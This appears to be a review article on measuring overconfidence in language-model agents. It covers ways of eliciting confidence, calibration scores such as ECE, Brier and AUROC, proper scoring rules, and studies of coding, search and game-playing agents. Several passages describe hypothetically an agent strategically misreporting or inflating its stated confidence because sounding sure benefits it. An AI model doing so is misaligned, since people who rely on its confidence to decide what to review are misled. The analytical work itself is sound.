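# Measuring overconfidence in language-model agents

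## Confidence, belief and the scores used to measure overconfidence

A language-model agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as search, code execution or file access. It is overconfident when it is, or says it is, surer of being right than its results warrant. Researchers usually measure this by asking the agent how likely it is to succeed and comparing its stated confidence, given as a probability or in words, with what happened. People who delegate work to agents can use these statements to decide which results to accept unread, which to send to a human reviewer and when to stop a run. The methods for evaluating stated confidence come from the study of probability forecasts, the psychology of judgement and earlier work on models that answer single questions.

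A coding agent might receive a bug report, edit two files and submit its fix with a stated confidence of 90% that it works, only for the project's tests to fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which a reviewing agent called a finished patch "a correct and complete fix" and gave it a 92% chance of success, but the patch failed.

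One failure doesn't show that a 90% estimate was too high, because a good forecaster who says 90% should still fail one time in ten. It takes many forecasts to show that the estimate was too high.

An agent may not act on the confidence it states. Suppose a broken fix does four times as much harm as a working one does good. Submitting is then worthwhile only above 80% confidence. This is the decision threshold, the confidence at which one action becomes better than another. An agent that states 90% confidence but declines to submit is behaving as if its estimate were below 80%.

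Judging whether an agent reported its estimate truthfully requires a notion of belief separate from the statement. Here, an agent's belief is the estimate that best predicts its choices across different questions about the same unknown. Suppose an agent says 90% and proves overconfident. If its choices also fit 90%, the failure points to estimation error, meaning that the belief itself was wrong. If its choices fit 50% and it said 90% because it gains from a confident report, the number is a strategic misreport. The two agents would look identical in a table of forecasts and results.

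*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) similarly distinguishes the uncertainty a model puts into words from its "intrinsic" uncertainty, which the paper ties to whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Repeatability is a useful stand-in for belief, but it is a weaker notion than the choice-based one, since an agent could repeat an answer every time and still refuse to bet on it.

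### Three ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a version in which the model sees the question again with its own full answer and returns a number from 0 to 100. This method needs only text, so it works on commercial models whose internals are closed, and it carries over easily to agents. Kaddour and colleagues ask the agent for P(IS), the "probability that I succeed", given whatever it can see at that moment.

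A model's stated confidence is itself generated text, with its own biases. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Stated confidence also depends on how the question is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence question, with different scales (0 to 1, 0 to 10, 0 to 100%) and different key words ("probability", "certainty", "confidence"). Stated confidence was less stable under these changes (robustness score 0.913) than under changes to the prompt that had produced the answer (0.986). In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude in the prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the model's internal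 probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats the raw number as "one noisy observation", which seems about right.

A second method reads confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes. One variant takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer does not score lower just because it is longer. Another, called P(True), shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and records the probability of the token "true". Both variants need access to token probabilities, and Matsnev (2026) points out in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* that most commercial interfaces do not provide it.

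Answer-token probabilities also apply to strings, while people usually care about meanings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, and a model that splits its probability between them looks less sure than it is. An answer's probability also depends on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this with five open models and four question-answering datasets, changing only the text in front of each answer and keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed. The token score averaged 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The models looked underconfident in most of the 20 model-and-dataset settings with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The token score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones (AUROC, defined below, where 0.5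 is chance) also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of stated confidence stayed at 0.702. The change of prompt reversed which method ranked answers better in 8 of the 20 settings, so a claim that either method beats the other is hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

The third method is sampling, in which the researcher asks the model the same question many times and takes the share of replies that agree with the most common one as the measure of confidence. Semantic entropy refines this by grouping the replies by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. Sampling detects answers that vary from one reply to the next, but it misses errors that the model makes every time.

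*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports how often models give consistent but wrong answers, using data from 53 people on a graduate course who drew 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 reached at least 80% self-agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini had lower average self-agreement (0.82 against 0.89) and was slightly more accurate. These are older models, but an exploratory check on newer ones from Anthropic, up to Claude Opus 4.7, showed the same pattern. Ding also compared the three methods on 50 of the questions. Their rank correlations with correctness were 0.31 for sampling, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the intervals are too wide to show which method is best.

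Sampling has two further drawbacks for agents. Drawing several samples at every step of a long run multiplies the computation required, and it is often unclear when two actions count as the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of two different database queries that return the same result, and two identical tool calls that return different results because the environment changed in between.

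The three numbers measure different things. Asking the model yields a claim about correctness, the token score measures how likely a piece of text is in a given context, and sampling measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. Any of them may track belief in some setting, but researchers have to show this case by case.

### What "overconfident" can mean

Psychologists have also used "overconfidence" for three different things, as Moore and Healy (2008) found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when she thinks she came top of the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief. For example, when people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the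 right number, such as the length of the Nile, the ranges are too narrow and contain it less than half the time.

An agent can show each of these forms of overconfidence separately. If it expects to solve 75 of 100 tasks and solves 56, it has overestimated. If it prefers its own patch to another model's better one, it has overplaced. If it forecasts between 55 and 57 solved tasks on every batch and the results run from 45 to 67, it is overprecise, because its range is far too narrow even though its central guess is fine.

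Most studies of agents ask for one probability per task, a design that Moore and Healy found to be a problem in studies of people. When an answer can only be right or wrong, being too sure that one got it right is both overestimation and overprecision, and the data cannot distinguish the two. Asking agents to predict how many tasks in a batch they will get right, and to give a range, reduces this problem.

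Their other result affects how to interpret a gap on a hard benchmark. In people, hard tasks produce overestimation together with underplacement, and easy tasks produce the reverse. Their explanation doesn't assume that people are vain. Suppose a student expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and she scores 2. Afterwards she has an impression of her score that is noisy but accurate on average. By Bayes's rule, she should combine that impression with her earlier expectation. If she weights them equally, her estimate will average 3.5, which is too high. She knows even less about her classmates' scores, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5 and she concludes that she did worse than they did.

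The same arithmetic applies to any forecaster that does not know in advance how hard a benchmark is, so even a sensible reasoner would show some overestimation on difficult tasks. Testing the agent on easy tasks too helps to distinguish such a reasoner, which should be underconfident on them, from an agent that reports 90% confidence regardless of difficulty.

### Gap, calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

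Let an agent attempt *n* tasks. For task *i*, write $c_i$ for its stated confidence and $y_i$ for the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus the success rate:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

The sign of the gap shows whether an agent is overconfident or underconfident on average, but errors in opposite directions cancel. An agent whose confidence is 20 points too low on half its tasks and 20 points too high on the other half has a gap of zero.

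Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents some of that cancelling. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right: of all the tasks given 70%, about 70% should succeed. To compute ECE, the researcher sorts the forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate within each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its share of the tasks. With $n_b$ tasks in bin *b*, mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$:

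$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar c_b\right|$$

ECE is always at least the size of the gap, and equals it when the errors in all bins are in the same direction. ECE also depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between forecast and result, so lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

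AUROC ignores the level of the numbers and looks only at their order. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success had the higher stated confidence, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1, y_j = 0)$$

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means no better than chance, and below 0.5 means the agent tends to be more confident when it fails.

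Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It assigns 90% confidence to 60 of them, of which 36 succeed, and 60% confidence to the other 40, of which 20 succeed. Mean confidence is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.56, so the gap is 0.22. The 90% bin is off by 0.30 and the 60% bin by 0.10, which gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22. For the Brier score, the 36 successes at 90% contribute 0.01 each, the 24 failures at 90% contribute 0.81 each, the 20 successes at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the 20 failures at 60% contribute 0.36 each. The total is 30.2, or 0.302 per task. For AUROC, there are 56 × 44 = 2,464 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and the lower in 480, and the other 1,264 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (720 + 632) / 2,464, or about 0.55.

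Two other forecasters are useful comparisons for this agent. One divides the tasks in the same way but gives the correct rates, 60% and 50%. The other gives 56% for every task.

| Forecaster | Gap | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% on 60 tasks and 60% on 40 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.302 | 0.55 |
| Same division, says 60% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.55 |
| Says 56% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.246 | 0.50 |

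The forecaster that always says 56% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which tasks to review. It still beats the original agent on the Brier score by a wide margin, even though the original agent's numbers are slightly informative. Allan Murphy's 1973 decomposition shows why. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the original agent, these three terms are 0.058, 0.0024 and 0.2464. Nearly all of its avoidable loss comes from inflated numbers, and correcting them completely would leave them almost as uninformative as before.

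Lin and colleagues produced a nearly constant forecaster by recalibrating a model's stated confidence. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and asked it at every step how likely the episode was to succeed. Its answers had an AUROC of 0.293, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. They then fitted a curve that maps stated confidence to observed success and never maps a higher confidence to a lower success rate. Calibration error fell below 0.001 and AUROC came to 0.498, because the curve replaced the forecasts with values close to the overall success rate. Judged only by calibration, the recalibrated forecasts would rank first of the four forecasters in the comparison.

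When a model's confidence discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers, reducing errors means withholding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual question answering between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only from about 0.95.

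AUROC also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of tasks. A benchmark that combines trivial tasks with impossible ones gives almost any forecaster a high score. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews measures from signal detection theory that are meant to correct for this. d′ measures how well the model does the task, meta-d′ measures how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and the ratio meta-d′/d′ measures the quality of the confidence relative to the skill.

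### Why the Brier score favours honest reports

Suppose an agent believes that a fix will work with probability *p* and reports *r*. By its own lights, the Brier loss it should expect is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the report *r*. It is zero when *r* equals the belief *p* and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when the agent reports its belief. An agent whose belief is 60% expects a loss of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%.

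Other plausible scores lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between the report and the result, the same agent's expected loss would be 0.6(1 − *r*) + 0.4*r* = 0.6 − 0.2*r*, which is lowest when the agent reports 100%.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution it believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Among forecasting tournaments, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

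The result shows only that an agent does best by reporting what it believes, even if that belief is wrong. An agent that is wrongly 90% confident still expects its best score from saying 90%. The score also gives the agent a reason to be honest only if it reaches the agent, for instance as a reward in training. Brier scores that a researcher computes afterwards give it no such reason. Even an agent that receives the score may inflate its number if it gains more from sounding sure than it loses on the score.

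### What changes when the forecaster is an agent

All of these scores suit sets of separate questions, each graded on its own. An agent's run is a long series of steps graded only once, at the end, and small error rates compound over those steps. Lin and colleagues note that if each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99, a 50-step run succeeds about 61% of the time and a 100-step run about 37%. An agent whose 99% confidence in each step is justified could therefore be badly overconfident if it were also 99% confident in the whole run.

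Multiplying the step confidences does not fix this in general, because steps are seldom independent. In an example from the same paper, two steps each succeed half the time, and the agent is perfectly calibrated on each, giving both 50% confidence. The product is 25%, but the true chance that both succeed is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if one always fails when the other succeeds. In real runs, steps seem to tend to succeed or fail together. With the open model Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, while 62% of runs actually got all 20 steps right. This comparison was possible only because ALFWorld comes with a planner that can grade each move. Most agent tasks have no way to check whether an individual step was correct.

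Measured overconfidence also depends on when the agent is asked for its confidence. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked uncertainty signals through long runs and found that they were of limited use for predicting failure early on. Agents often switched from one line of search to another, and their stated confidence became much more predictive after the last switch. Pooling forecasts from different moments can hide large errors. In Lin and colleagues' runs of Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the pooled calibration error was a moderate 0.125. But the agent was 17 points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth. Part of that change comes from selection, since most runs that last six steps are going badly.

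A confidence score can also appear to predict failure when it only reflects the length of the run. Matsnev multiplied the confidences from each step of a run and got AUROC values of 0.90 and above on ALFWorld with GPT-5.1. He then replaced the confidences with random numbers and, separately, with one divided by the number of steps. These substitutes scored between 0.92 and 0.99. Failed runs on that benchmark tend to be long, so a score that shrinks with length predicts failure without any contribution from the agent. A fair baseline for the agent's forecast uses only the number of steps taken so far, because the final length isn't known during the run.

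Low success rates make agents more likely to score as overconfident. Agent benchmarks tend to be hard, and the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues found to be overconfident succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks. When 22% of tasks succeed, average confidence can exceed the success rate by up to 0.78 but fall below it by at most 0.22, so even random confidence values would look overconfident. On such benchmarks, any instruction that lowers the agent's confidence on every task will improve its calibration, whether or not it helps the agent spot its failures. Brier scores also cannot be compared directly between benchmarks with different success rates, because always giving the base rate earns 0.246 when 56% of tasks succeed and 0.098 when 11% do.

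Agent runs are slow and expensive, so samples are small. With 100 tasks and a 35% success rate, the success rate is uncertain by about 9 points either way. A sample that size is large enough to establish a gap of 40 points but too small for most questions about discrimination. Kaddour and colleagues, using 100 tasks, report one AUROC of 0.62 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and another of 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70). Taking forecasts at several moments in the same run does not enlarge the sample much, because they all share one outcome.

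Finally, asking an agent how confident it is may change how well it performs, and so change the overconfidence being measured. Matsnev compared three prompts. The first asked for a confidence at every step, the second also kept those confidences in the agent's memory, and the third added a question about whether the user's request was clear enough. Averaged over five models and five benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0%. In runs where only the longest prompt failed, the agent had often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was ambiguous and little on what to do next, an effect he calls capability dilution. The average drop is small, not much larger than would be expected by chance with about 2,500 runs per prompt. The drop on REAL, a set of tasks on simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%, is harder to attribute to chance. Because all three prompts asked for a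 confidence, the experiment cannot show how asking for one at all affects success.

Evidence from single answers suggests the opposite. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* repeated its eight tasks without the confidence question and found that accuracy did not change, though the internal probabilities of base models (those without instruction training) shifted modestly. Both results may be right, because a single confidence question after one answer is a much lighter burden than a question at each of 30 steps.

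Kaddour and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the question to a second agent. It runs on the same underlying model, can read the code but cannot change it or run tests, and does not affect the original run. The drawback is that the agent making the forecast did not make the choices during the run and has a different history from the agent that did. A mismatch between the forecast and those choices would therefore not show that either agent had misreported what it believed.

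## Agents' forecasts of their own success, checked against results

The most direct way to measure an agent's overconfidence is to collect forecasts on many tasks and compare them with the results. Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts for coding agents before, during and after the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The benchmark's average task involves 107 lines across about four files. Three models from November and December 2025 attempted the tasks: OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. For each model, a separate agent running on that same model made the forecasts.

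### Before, during and after a coding task

Before the work began, the forecasting agent could read the task description and the code. Afterwards, it could also read the finished patch. In a variant of the later forecast, the prompt included an instruction to look for bugs before giving a number. The table shows the average forecast under each prompt and how well the forecasts ranked successes above failures (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

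| Model | Success rate | Forecast before | Forecast after | After, looking for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every average forecast was at least 20 points above the success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of forecasts for failed tasks were at 70% or higher, while only 11% of forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard tasks.

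The AUROC values are all fairly close to chance, and with only 100 tasks their intervals are wide. Claude's interval is 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. For all three models, forecasts made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after it, by 0.02 to 0.09. If seeing the patch made no difference, all three models would show this pattern about one time in eight.

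Surprisingly, seeing a finished patch didn't improve the agents' forecasts. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. On one task, in the web browser qutebrowser, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before starting because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a required setting without outside documentation. After reading the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% and wrote that the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

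The researchers also collected forecasts during the work by showing the forecasting agent the first 25%, 50% and 75% of each run. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The 17% was below Claude's success rate, but a Claude agent that then reviewed the finished patches gave an average of 61%.

Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, so falling confidence was not a useful warning of failure. Claude's confidence fell a little more in the runs that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. For the other two models, a rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have been about as likely to stop a run that was going to succeed as one that was going to fail. Such a rule would also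 need different checkpoints, because nobody knows during a run when it is 75% complete.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

The bug-finding prompt lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for every model. Claude's calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.24. But on a benchmark this hard, lowering every forecast would also have improved calibration. A prompt that adds information should lower forecasts more for failing patches than for working ones.

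Kaddour and colleagues tested this by averaging the drop in confidence separately for working and failing patches. For GPT the drops were 11 and 12 points, so the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence about equally whether or not the patch worked. They also fitted a curve that adjusts GPT's ordinary forecasts to match the outcomes, which reduced its calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Using the curve takes less computation than a longer review, but fitting it requires a set of tasks with known outcomes.

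The prompt may have done more for the other two models. Gemini's forecasts fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. AUROC rose for both. With 100 tasks, neither difference is large enough to rule out chance (p = 0.18 and 0.09), but one case shows how the prompt could help. A failing patch to the library catalogue Open Library added a new identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

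Combining forecasts shows again that calibration and discrimination don't always improve together. Taking the lower of the forecasts from before and after the work reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 but left its AUROC almost unchanged at 0.57. Taking the higher of the two gave GPT's best AUROC, 0.68, but also its largest overconfidence gap, 44 points. The higher forecast might therefore be more useful for choosing which patches to review first, but it is too overconfident to be read as a probability.

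### Confidence over the course of a run

The forecasts that fell during the run came from an observer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) instead asked the working agent to forecast its own success after every tool call. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of software fixes, and allowed up to 70 calls per task. They tested ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025). In the prompt, they told each agent that they were evaluating the accuracy of its forecasts, not its success at the task.

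All ten models were overconfident. Anthropic's Sonnet models, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 (October 2024) to Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others, which surprised the researchers.

The Sonnet models' discrimination, or ability to tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they solved and slowly on tasks they failed, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up. Early forecasts were therefore more useful for spotting failures than forecasts near the end of the run, though discrimination recovered in several of the models when they were asked again after submitting.

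It isn't clear why confidence rose in this study and fell in the one by Kaddour and colleagues. The studies differ in their benchmarks, their models and which agent makes the forecast. The observer's prompt also asked it to look for signs of confusion, which may have lowered its forecasts. Asking an observer and the working agent to forecast the same runs, with the same wording, would help settle this.

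Lin and colleagues also asked the agent doing the task to forecast its own success, and found that it was overconfident late in the task in all four of their configurations. Two of these used ALFWorld, the text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps. Forecasts from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, were 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Those from Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) were 30 points too high early on and 83 points too high at the end.

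Part of this is again selection, since successful runs tend to finish early. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by carrying each finished run's last forecast forward, so their averages always cover every task. But the ALFWorld agents could have adjusted their forecasts for how long they had been working. On the Qwen runs, a simple forecast using only the number of steps so far had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for the agent's own forecast.

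The same agents were underconfident about their individual moves. Qwen's confidence in its next action was 22 to 31 points too low on average, even late in the run, when its forecast for the whole task was far too high. Yet the agents' confidence gave no warning at the first wrong move of a run, when Qwen stated 86% confidence in the action and Llama 84%. Only about one in ten of those runs succeeded.

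The newest frontier model in these studies is Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), which Lin and colleagues ran on 28 August 2026. On the HotpotQA questions, it was more accurate than the 2024 model Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%) but had about twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). It was overconfident at every step, by 25 points early in the run and 61 points late, although the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Its forecasts ranked successes above failures more reliably than the step count did, the reverse of the ALFWorld result. Whether stated confidence beats such a simple baseline seems to depend on the task and the model.

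### Web search and task difficulty

Search agents can also be badly overconfident, but their confidence has proved more useful for ranking answers. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models from August 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on BrowseComp. The questions in BrowseComp have short answers that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. Each agent searched, answered and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When confidence was between 90 and 94, the better of the two models was right 53% of the time.

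However, accuracy was close to zero when stated confidence was below 70%, and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%. Stated confidence was therefore useful for ranking answers, even though it was a poor estimate of the probability of being correct. Ou and colleagues had agents restart, up to ten times, if their confidence was below a cutoff set on separate questions. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 34% to 52% with an average of 3.8 attempts. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 48%.

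The agents' prompt may have affected the results. Under its instructions, they had to assume that every question had an answer and never reply that they couldn't find one. An agent that found nothing therefore had to guess, and could express doubt only through its confidence score. This could help explain why low scores were such a reliable sign of failure.

Overconfidence on these benchmarks may partly reflect their difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that difficulty matters. The preregistered study gave 11 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025 a mixture of question sets, without tools. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier science and reading questions, much as Moore and Healy found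 in people.

To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the true figure was 10%. Overconfidence increased with difficulty about four times as steeply in ordinary chat models as in reasoning models.

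Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because models with similar accuracy on the same questions can differ greatly in calibration. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had search agents answer 830 BrowseComp questions from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. With the same search engine, GPT-4.1 (April 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 (both May 2025) all scored between 35% and 37%, but their calibration errors were 55%, 25% and 13% respectively. GPT-5 (August 2025) was right 70% of the time, with a calibration error of 9%. Comparing models at equal accuracy is much more informative than comparing gaps between confidence and accuracy from different benchmarks.

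### Scoring only the moments when an agent acts

Some systems let an agent act alone when its stated confidence is above a cutoff and call in a person when it is below. How well this works depends on how often the agent is right when its confidence is above the cutoff. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, measured something close to this in a variant of chess with hidden information. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and estimated the probability that each enemy piece was royal.

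Joshi then looked at captures of pieces to which the model had given a probability of 0.5 or more. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2026, only 1 of 62 captures took the royal piece. The other results were 2 of 14 for GPT-5 mini (August 2025), 7 of 24 for Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), 4 of 10 for the same model with a larger output limit, and 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are small, and 4 of 8 may be consistent with good calibration. The extreme result comes from one model, Flash-Lite, which a separate benchmark had ranked the worst calibrated of 15.

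Scoring only the tasks an agent attempts also selects for overestimates. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success on every task, but its estimates vary at random, with half at 30% and half at 70%. The estimates average 50%, so the overall gap between predicted and actual success is zero. If the agent attempts only the tasks it rates at 70%, it still succeeds on half of them, and the measured gap is 20 points. The score leaves out the underestimates because the agent never attempts those tasks.

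Another reason, in the chess game, is that players capture pieces partly because they are easy to capture, and Joshi notes that such pieces are less likely to be royal. A player who took this into account would state a lower probability that the piece is royal, so the errors are real, but they come from an unfavourable sample of the model's beliefs. The rules also allow several wrong captures in a game but at most one right one. This wouldn't make a well-calibrated player look overconfident, but it gives extra weight to games in which the model's beliefs were poor.

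To avoid the bias of scoring only at captures, Joshi scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's beliefs on every turn, excluding the opening moves, when the king must still be royal. The model's Brier scores were still worse than those of a player who gives every enemy piece the same probability, by 0.059 in the first batch of games and 0.070 in the second. At the moment of capture in the first batch, the difference was about 0.124. So the model was overconfident in general, but looking only at captures made the problem seem about twice as large.

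None of the methods Joshi tried could reliably do better than assigning equal probabilities, even one with access to the game's internal state. The opponent transferred its royal status at nearly random times, so there was little to infer. The model was wrong to state high confidence about something it had no good way of knowing.

### Do agents overrate their own work?

A model may be overconfident in an answer because the answer is its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this by placing the same answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asking the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models: two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024), Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Google's Gemma 3 (2025).

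On multiple-choice questions, the models' stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when an answer appeared to be their own rather than the user's. The difference was 27 points when the models chose from a scale of phrases such as "somewhat high" instead of giving a percentage. For GPT-5.2 (December 2025), the differences were smaller, at 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect.

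The researchers recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, because this improved calibration. But the models rated all four options for each question, so three quarters of the ratings were for wrong answers. Lowering every rating would improve calibration on such a set, as it did for GPT with the bug-finding prompt. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the models got better at recognising wrong answers.

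The evidence that agents favour their own work is weaker in coding. When Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches on 25 tasks, both models preferred GPT's. GPT forecast 74% success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini forecast 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. GPT also solved more of the full set of tasks, so its preference for its own patches may reflect their quality. Ownership also can't explain the study's main result, that forecasts were far too high, because the prompt presented each patch as a proposal to review.

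### When failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether overconfidence leads to bad decisions. They offered models contracts in series of nine. Each contract was for a short Python task, and it paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. It wrote the code and learned the result only if it accepted. Earlier contracts in the series stayed in view.

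Half the tasks came from a set of 271 that every model in the original group had solved, and half from a set of 193 that none had solved. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn $0.50 per contract. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning so that a model couldn't solve a task before deciding whether to accept it. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and dated from 2024 and 2025.

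Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Being more selective made better use of its ability to tell feasible tasks from impossible ones, though that ability, measured by AUROC, didn't improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its choices, and its profit stayed near zero. Newer and larger models didn't always learn more. Claude Opus 4, for example, did worse than all the Sonnet models.

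No model fully corrected its forecasts. Even at the ninth contract, every model's average stated confidence was above 50%, although the prompt included a warning that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5's acceptances fell much more than its stated confidence did.

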